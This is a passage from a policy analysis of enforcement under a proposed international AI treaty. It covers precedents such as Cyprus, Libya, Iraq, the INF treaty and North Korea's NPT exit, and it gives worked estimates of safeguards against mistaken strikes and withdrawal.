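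Review after the intervention was slow. The European Court of Human Rights later found that Turkey had denied some 180,000 Greek Cypriots the right to return home and had not compensated people for lost property (Aksar, *The European Court of Human Rights and the Cyprus Problem*). In 2014, forty years after the landing, the Court ordered Turkey to pay Cyprus €90 million, and Turkey refused.

The case lends some support to Scher and colleagues' approach of stating the limits in writing. Turkey could use the treaty to argue that its first operation was legal, but the words "sole aim" also gave other governments a standard for rejecting the second.

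### The African Union and Burundi

Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, gives the Union, rather than individual members, the right to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Assembly of heads of state must first approve the intervention by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority.

In 2015 Burundi's president, Pierre Nkurunziza, sought a third term that his opponents considered unconstitutional, and hundreds of people died in the violence that followed. On 17 December the Union's Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 and gave Burundi 96 hours to accept it. If Burundi refused, the council planned to ask the Assembly to use Article 4(h). Nkurunziza threatened to fight the troops. About six weeks later, the Assembly decided not to send them without his consent and sent a delegation of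 leaders instead. The Union has never used Article 4(h).

The requirement for a vote kept any single neighbour from claiming the Union's authority for an invasion, but it also meant that nobody intervened. The leaders may have been right to hold back, because troops who had to fight their way in could have started a wider war. But a UN commission reported in 2017 that it had reasonable grounds to believe Burundian officials had committed crimes against humanity. Some of the leaders who made the decision had extended their own time in office and were reluctant to see the Union act against a president for doing the same. Governments with large AI programmes would have a similar conflict of interest if they had to vote on a strike against another country's programme.

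### Libya and the responsibility to protect

In 2005 UN members endorsed the responsibility to protect, the principle that every state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They also declared themselves "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council, case by case, if a state manifestly failed to do so. Despite its name, the principle does not oblige other states to intervene.

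The Council applied it in Libya in March 2011, when Muammar Gaddafi's forces were advancing on the rebel city of Benghazi. Resolution 1973 authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but excluded a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted for it, and Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstained. NATO aircraft continued bombing long after Benghazi was safe, and rebels captured and killed Gaddafi in October. In 2016 a House of Commons committee concluded that a limited operation to protect civilians had drifted into a policy of regime change, and that the British government had failed to verify the real threat to civilians.

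The resolution was most effective where it was specific. It ruled out an occupation, and none followed, but it did not mention regime change or set an end date, and the operation continued until the regime had fallen. Article XII's explicit ban on regime change is therefore an improvement. Even with such a ban, NATO governments could have argued that civilians would never be safe under Gaddafi, and an attacker could argue just as easily that a government that had once hidden a cluster would do so again.

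Brazil responded in November 2011 with a proposal called "responsibility while protecting". Brazil wanted states to exhaust peaceful means first, to keep any use of force within the terms of its authorisation, and to cause less harm than they prevented. It also wanted the Security Council to monitor how states carried out its resolutions. Western governments objected that a strict requirement to try peaceful means first could delay urgent action, and the UN never adopted the proposal. Russia and China cited Libya when they vetoed resolutions on Syria, even though those resolutions authorised no force. Overreach in one intervention can therefore make the Council less likely to act in the next crisis.

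### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Scher and colleagues cite the treatment of Iraq in the 1990s as a precedent for Protective Actions. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction under inspection. When Iraq obstructed the inspectors, the United States and Britain bombed it for four days in December 1998. The inspectors had left just before the attack and did not return for almost four years.

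In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and warned of "serious consequences". Inspectors went back and found no active weapons programmes. On 7 March 2003 their chief, Hans Blix, told the Council that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, but the United States and Britain invaded within two weeks.

The United States and Britain could not get a new UN Security Council resolution authorising force against Iraq in 2003, so they relied on old ones. In 1990 the Council had authorised force to free Kuwait, and in 1991 it had made a ceasefire conditional on Iraq's disarmament. The British Attorney General argued that Iraq's breaches had revived the 1990 authority, twelve years after the war over Kuwait. Many other lawyers and governments disagreed.

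The evidence that Iraq had banned weapons was also wrong. Claims that it had mobile biological weapons laboratories came largely from an informant known as Curveball, who later admitted making them up. In 2004 American investigators concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons. The British inquiry into the war found in 2016 that the government had joined the invasion before exhausting peaceful options, so the invasion was not a last resort.

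Publishing evidence before the Iraq war helped inspectors expose a false claim, but it did not prevent the war. The United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency documents that supposedly showed Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. About a month later, the agency told the Security Council that the documents were forgeries. The war still began, because the inspectors could not delay the attack.

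### Whether a state can consent in advance

Article XII relies mainly on self-defence, which covers few of the cases that worry its drafters. States might avoid that problem by consenting, when they join the agreement, to the use of force against them. Kareklas sets out the arguments for this: a sovereign state may limit its own sovereignty, a state that agreed to an act cannot complain of it, and treaties bind those who make them. The British lawyer Ian Brownlie accepted that a treaty could grant a right of armed intervention. For example, a 1903 treaty let the United States intervene to preserve Cuba's independence, and American troops occupied the country from 1906 to 1909.

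Kareklas concludes the opposite. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot set aside by agreement. The ban on the use of force is the standard example. Article 103 of the UN Charter also gives members' Charter obligations priority over their obligations under other treaties.

But foreign troops that enter at a government's invitation do not break the ban on force. The disagreement is over whether earlier consent binds a government that now objects. If the government can withdraw its consent, a violator will do so as soon as it expects an attack. If it cannot, the treaty allows force against an unwilling state, which the peremptory ban seems to forbid. In 2011 the Institute of International Law, an association of scholars, took the cautious view that military assistance based on a treaty still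 needs a fresh request in each case. Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act suggests that many states think otherwise, but nobody has tested it against a government that objected.

States could also argue that they never freely consented. In the 1960s Cyprus told the UN that the other governments had imposed the Treaty of Guarantee on it. Scher and colleagues propose using economic sanctions, where necessary, to bring reluctant states into their agreement. The Vienna Convention voids treaties obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force, but most lawyers do not extend that rule to economic pressure.

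None of this helps against states that never joined. Article XII covers them too, but a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent.

Consent is a much safer basis for acts that fall short of an attack. A Party could agree to let inspectors living at a data centre switch it off. Article VII of the MIRI draft already lets the coalition consider devices that would let the Executive Council disable chips when it cannot verify compliance. A state that had accepted such a device would find it hard to argue that using it was an armed attack.

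### Comparing safeguards

The table compares six safeguards, with rough estimates of the delay.

| Safeguard | Abuse it makes harder | What it does not prevent | Delay before force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval by states outside the dispute | Pretexts, and one government's misreading | Mistakes that all the states share | Six hours to a day for a panel on call, weeks for a summit |
| Published evidence | Forged or exaggerated claims | An attack by a state that ignores criticism | A few hours to protect sources |
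| Fixed list of means | Invasion and attacks on leaders | A strike on the wrong building | None |
| Expiry date | Drift towards new aims, and the revival of old authority | Damage in the first days | None at the start |
| Compensation | Careless attacks | Attacks by states that refuse to pay | None |
| Duty limited to sanctions | Dragging reluctant states into war | Abuse by states that volunteer to use force | None |

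Of the limits on intervention, requiring outside approval does the most to prevent mistakes. Suppose five states could destroy a data centre, and each has a 3 per cent chance in a given year of mistaking a particular harmless site for a forbidden project. If any of them may act alone, the chance that at least one makes that mistake is 14 per cent. If two must independently reach the same conclusion, the chance falls below 1 per cent. If the project is real and each state has a 70 per cent chance of recognising it, requiring two to agree lowers the chance of action only from 99.8 to 97 per cent.

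These figures depend on the states judging independently. American and British claims about mobile laboratories in Iraq both relied on the same informant, Curveball, so the two governments' agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The approving states would need to see the original evidence and ask where it came from.

An expiry date would have removed the legal argument for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and made NATO return to the Security Council during the Libyan war. Russia or China might then have vetoed an extension while the rebels were still fighting, so an expiry date can also end a justified action too early. Having a panel decide renewals by majority vote would reduce that risk.

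Requiring an attacker to pay compensation for a mistaken strike would make it demand stronger evidence before acting. Suppose a state values stopping a real project at 100 and would itself lose 10 from a mistaken strike. On average, it gains by striking if the chance of guilt is above about 9 per cent. If compensation raised its loss to 100, that threshold would rise to 50 per cent. To avoid discouraging justified action as well, a common fund could pay the compensation when the panel had approved the strike, and the attacker would pay only when it had acted without approval. Because an attacker might refuse to pay, as Turkey refused to pay Cyprus, it would be sensible to collect deposits from the Parties when they join.

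A duty limited to sanctions would resemble how the UN Charter works in practice. The Security Council can order every member to impose sanctions. The Charter also provided for agreements under which members would supply troops, but no state ever concluded one, so in practice the Council only authorises willing members to use force. An AI treaty could likewise require every Party to stop selling chips to a violator while leaving each free to refuse to fight.

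### A false alarm at an air base

Suppose an informant tells state E that its rival, state D, has 10,000 AI chips at an air base. Satellite images show a new, heavily cooled building that draws about 15 megawatts. In fact, D's officers are secretly mining bitcoin there. Their machines use a lot of power but cannot train an AI model, and D's generals deny everything because they are keeping the profits.

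The weak version of the treaty keeps Article XII as drafted, while the strong version adds a panel of three states, allied with neither side, that can order a suspected site to shut down within 12 hours.

| Hours after the tip | Weak version | Strong version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | E decides that the evidence is credible and the case urgent | E gives its evidence to the panel |
| 6 | E prepares its aircraft | The panel orders D to switch off the site and admit inspectors within 24 hours |
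| 18 | E's aircraft take off | Thermal images show that the building has cooled |
| 20 | E bombs the building, killing nine people, and publishes its statement | Inspectors travel to the base |
| 30 | D demands a review | Inspectors open the racks |
| 34 | E looks for a second site | The panel clears D, and E pays for the lost income |

In the weak version, the mistake is hard to correct. E promised in its statement that the attacks will stop when D surrenders its AI chips, but D has none. E may conclude that D moved them before the strike. The coalition could certify that there is no project, but if E is an ally of the United States or China, that government can block the certificate. Meanwhile, D has to decide whether to retaliate for nine deaths, knowing that E will call any retaliation a breach of the treaty.

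The strong version depends on D's cooperation, and a proud or frightened government might refuse to switch the site off. The panel could then authorise a measure from the fixed list, such as cutting the power line to the base. A measure that took effect at hour 24 would still harm an innocent state, but much less than bombing would, and D could repair the line.

If D had been training a forbidden model on 10,000 chips since the tip, the run would be about 35 per cent complete by then. The strong version would take four hours longer than the weak one to stop the project, provided E prepared while the panel deliberated. That delay would change the outcome only for clusters of about 29,000 to 35,000 chips, whose runs would finish during those four hours. Larger clusters would finish before either version could stop them.

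## Violators that are great powers, and members that leave

In the false alarm at the air base, the panel could order state D to switch off the site because D had reason to fear the other Parties. The United States and China would be the hardest states to punish because they would have much less to fear. Each can block the UN Security Council from imposing sanctions or authorising force, and each has nuclear weapons, which would make a strike on its data centres extremely dangerous. They are also the states best able to break an AI treaty, since by the estimate cited earlier they hold about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity.

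### What the consensus rule blocks

The MIRI draft further protects them by letting either government veto an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. Under the same rule, either government could leave the technical body without a head by refusing every candidate when the Executive Council fills the post, which it does every four years. Council members also pay the coalition's regular budget, so at first all the money would come from the two governments that most need monitoring.

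The need for joint consent works against a violator in one case. Under the rules that Scher and colleagues propose, a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site have approved it in writing. A disagreement between the inspectors therefore prevents the run from starting, whereas a disagreement between the two governments about an inspection lets the suspected project continue. A treaty between rivals is stronger when the dangerous activity needs both sides' consent than when the response does. The drafters could apply this principle to large clusters by allowing them to operate only while inspectors from both countries are in the building, though this would not help with undeclared clusters.

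### The missile treaty, 2014 to 2019

The two governments would have to rely mainly on their own intelligence, and on the threat to stop keeping the agreement, to enforce it against each other. The United States and Russia were in this position under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two superpowers had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. But their right to inspect each other's sites ended in May 2001, and the only forum for complaints was a commission of the parties themselves.

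American intelligence believed that Russia began secretly developing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes how Russia allegedly disguised the tests. Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which was legal for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test looked lawful, but together they allowed Russia to develop a missile that could fly a forbidden distance from a mobile launcher. A state could prepare to break a compute cap similarly by testing training methods in small permitted runs while building a large cluster officially meant for running finished models.

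| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2008 | The United States reportedly notices suspicious activity |
| July 2014 | It publicly finds Russia in violation |
| November 2016 | The treaty's commission meets and makes no progress |
| December 2016 | Russia apparently deploys the missile |
| December 2017 | The United States announces penalties for companies involved and research on a missile of its own |
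| 4 December 2018 | It declares a material breach and gives Russia 60 days to comply |
| 2 February 2019 | Both sides suspend the treaty |
| 2 August 2019 | The American withdrawal takes effect and the treaty ends |

American intelligence convinced Washington that Russia had broken the treaty more than four years before NATO's members first jointly said so, in December 2018. Russia denied the violation throughout and accused the United States of installing missile-defence launchers in Europe that could also fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 it offered to display the 9M729 missile if the United States would demonstrate that its launchers in Romania could not fire forbidden missiles. Washington insisted that Russia destroy the missile, since seeing it on display would not show how far it could fly.

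The United States also threatened to match Russia. The treaty allowed research on forbidden missiles but not flight tests, so American engineers could start work in 2017. They tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after the treaty ended. The threat was credible, but it did not bring Russia back into compliance. Russia had complained since the mid-2000s that the treaty denied it weapons that neighbours such as China were building, so it had less reason to fear the treaty's end.

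The case is an imperfect test of such threats, because by the end the United States also wanted to leave. When President Trump announced the withdrawal in October 2018, he cited China's missiles as well as Russia's violation. After that, neither side made a serious effort to save the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month*.

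A similar threat had worked better in the 1980s. NATO deployed American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles, and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to eliminate its own. The treaty removed missiles already aimed at the Soviet Union, whereas in 2017 the United States could offer only not to build new ones. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 also contributed to the agreement.

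### Threatening to resume an AI programme

The United States could spend five years arguing partly because, as Defense Secretary James Mattis said in 2017, the violation gave Russia no "significant military advantage". An AI violator might gain a large advantage much sooner. The MIRI draft's restrictions on research would also forbid much of the kind of preparation that let the United States test its missile so quickly. A government that resumed AI development would already have the chips, but it would have to catch up on methods.

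The United States could catch up with a Chinese violation more easily than China could with an American one. If one country secretly improved its methods threefold in a year, the rate cited earlier, the other would need three times as much computing power to match it. The United States has about five times China's capacity, so it could offset a Chinese lead in methods of roughly 18 months with hardware alone. China could not do the same if the United States cheated. A threat to resume would therefore restrain China more than the United States, and Beijing would have good reason to demand stricter inspections in return for signing.

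The threat also loses credibility if the government making it believes that superintelligence would kill everyone. That government could still take smaller steps, such as excluding the other side's inspectors or raising its own training limit by the amount of the breach, but these steps would also weaken the treaty it was trying to save.

### Leaving under Article XV

A Party that no longer accepts the rules may also leave openly. Article XV of the MIRI draft lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the agreement have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with six under the missile treaty and three under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). During that year it must either place its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under Council-approved control outside its territory or make them permanently inoperable.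 After it leaves, other states may still take Protective Actions if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. Meeting them would also be very expensive, since 500,000 H100s cost about $15.6 billion at the price cited earlier, and hospitals, banks and the armed forces may depend on the chips. A government that gave them up would lose the means to do what the treaty forbids, so one that wanted superintelligence would do better to keep the chips and cheat, or to leave without notice. Article XV may therefore be most useful as a warning to the other Parties, who would have good reason to suspect a state that left and kept its hardware.

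If the United States or China gave notice of withdrawal, it would still sit on the Council that must approve who takes control of its chips, and could reject every proposal. The drafters could fix this by suspending a Council member's vote on its own departure. They would also need to keep inspectors in place for the whole notice period, since a large cluster could finish a forbidden run within days.

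One departure could set off others. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that states with their own hardware may join the AI race if they aren't sure that anyone can stop a project outside the agreement. Suppose five member states have enough chips to race. The first leaves whatever the others do, the second leaves if one has left, the third if two have, and so on until all five have left. If the coalition could persuade the second state to wait until two others had left, nobody would follow the first. Above all, the coalition therefore has to convince the most nervous remaining member that it can contain the state that left.

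### North Korea's exit

North Korea ordered the IAEA's inspectors out on 27 December 2002, two weeks before it announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT (Arms Control Association, *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*). It claimed that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It had suspended its 1993 notice one day before that notice expired, and it argued that it therefore owed only one more day.

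Nobody settled whether this was valid. Even if North Korea had to restart the three-month notice period, it ended on 10 April 2003. China and Russia had blocked an American-led attempt to agree on a Security Council statement, according to the Acronym Institute, which follows disarmament diplomacy. At the next NPT meeting, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that the members did not have to decide whether the country still belonged to the treaty.

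North Korea's agreement to admit inspectors lasted only as long as it was a party to the NPT, as the American Society of International Law's *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* points out. A valid withdrawal would therefore have ended the inspectors' rights, even over plutonium that North Korea had produced as a member.

The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions over the withdrawal. It first imposed nuclear sanctions on the country in October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test and three years and nine months after the withdrawal announcement. After a second test in 2009, the Council demanded in Resolution 1874 that North Korea "immediately retract its announcement of withdrawal" (Nautilus Institute, *Full Text of UN Resolution 1874*). North Korea refused. By the end of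 2017 it had carried out six tests, and the Council had banned most of its main exports. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the sanctions.

Sanctions made North Korea's nuclear programme more expensive, but they began after the country had a bomb. An AI coalition that waited for proof of a dangerous model would repeat this mistake. It could instead agree to impose sanctions as soon as a member expels inspectors or keeps chips after withdrawing.

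### Duties that outlive membership

International law allows some treaty duties to survive withdrawal. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, leaving ends a state's duty to perform the treaty unless the treaty provides otherwise, but it does not cancel obligations that arose earlier from carrying out the treaty. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing foreign investments for 20 years after a state leaves. An AI treaty could likewise state that the duty to surrender chips continues until the former member has fulfilled it. A similar clause might not lawfully keep the former member exposed to Protective Actions, because a treaty cannot override the UN Charter's ban on force.

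North Korea had to obey the Security Council's sanctions resolutions whether or not it was still in the NPT, because it remained a member of the UN. The Council can therefore also impose duties on a state that has left an AI treaty, unless that state or a close ally can veto the resolution.

A more practical method is to attach the duties to the equipment. In 2009 the Security Council urged nuclear suppliers to require that inspections of exported equipment continue even if the buyer ended its agreements with the IAEA, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Arms Resolution Passed at UN Summit*. The Council also said suppliers should be able to demand the return of plutonium or enriched uranium produced with their exports. AI suppliers could write similar terms into chip sales, or lease the chips and end the lease when a state withdraws. If the buyer kept the chips anyway, a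 hardware licence could expire. These measures would work best against states that import chips and worst against the United States, which designs most of them, and China, which is developing replacements.

### The case against relying on a treaty

Sceptics conclude from cases like these that an AI treaty would restrain only the states that least need restraining. One of their examples is the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders as it gave up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The memorandum set no penalty for a breach, and Russia could veto any response by the Security Council.

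The sceptics' second argument is that a flawed treaty favours cheats. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme, with tens of thousands of staff, for years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. The United States had already renounced such weapons. Similarly, an AI treaty might give the lead to the most dangerous developer if cautious companies stopped while a secretive government continued. The convention has no inspectors, so it is weak evidence about a limit on chips, which inspectors can count. It is more relevant to the MIRI draft's ban on research, which a small team could break without a large data centre.

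Supporters reply that treaties can delay even a determined state. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and tested its first bomb 21 years later, though the treaty was not responsible for all of that delay, since North Korea could not have built a bomb in 1985 anyway. The freeze it accepted in 1994 is better evidence, because its reactor at Yongbyon was running before the freeze, stood idle for about eight years, and started again in 2003. The missile treaty also partly supports their case, because two superpowers destroyed weapons they valued and apparently kept to the ban for well over a decade.

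Delaying superintelligence, however, is enough only if people use the time to make it safe. Scher and colleagues note that the NPT probably limited the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the bomb. They do not think the world could survive even one comparable failure with superintelligence.

Whether a flawed treaty is better than none depends on how likely cheating is and how much more dangerous it would be than an open race. Suppose an open race carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, a treaty that everyone keeps carries 5 per cent, and a treaty that a rival secretly breaks carries 50 per cent. The treaty then lowers the risk as long as the chance of cheating is below about 56 per cent. If the rival's secret project were reckless enough to raise the 50 per cent risk to 90 per cent, that threshold would fall to about 29 per cent. These numbers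 are invented, but they show that a treaty can be worth having even if cheating is fairly likely. A sceptic has to argue that cheating is very likely or that a secret project would be far more dangerous than an open race.

### Whether fear would change the incentives

Supporters also reply, in line with the Manhattan Trap argument, that states would not want to cheat if they understood the danger. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, argues that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, while a misaligned superintelligence would not.

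Scher also acknowledges how attractive AI looks. He compares the market for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, worth about $10 billion when governments restricted them in the 1980s, with Nvidia's value of $4 trillion. This exaggerates the gap because it compares the size of a market with the total value of a company's shares. Still, governments would give up far more by restricting AI than they did by restricting those chemicals.

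Both governments would also have to share this fear. If only one expected superintelligence to kill everyone, its threat to resume development would be empty. The treaty would then favour the less frightened government, which could cheat without worrying that its rival would follow.

Shared evidence might bring their views closer. Article XIII of the MIRI draft lets the technical body test new AI models, and share detailed results with governments or the public if its head thinks this may be necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. But the tests cover models trained within the treaty's limits, which the drafters set to keep new models from becoming dangerous. The results might therefore reassure a doubtful government instead of alarming it as intended.
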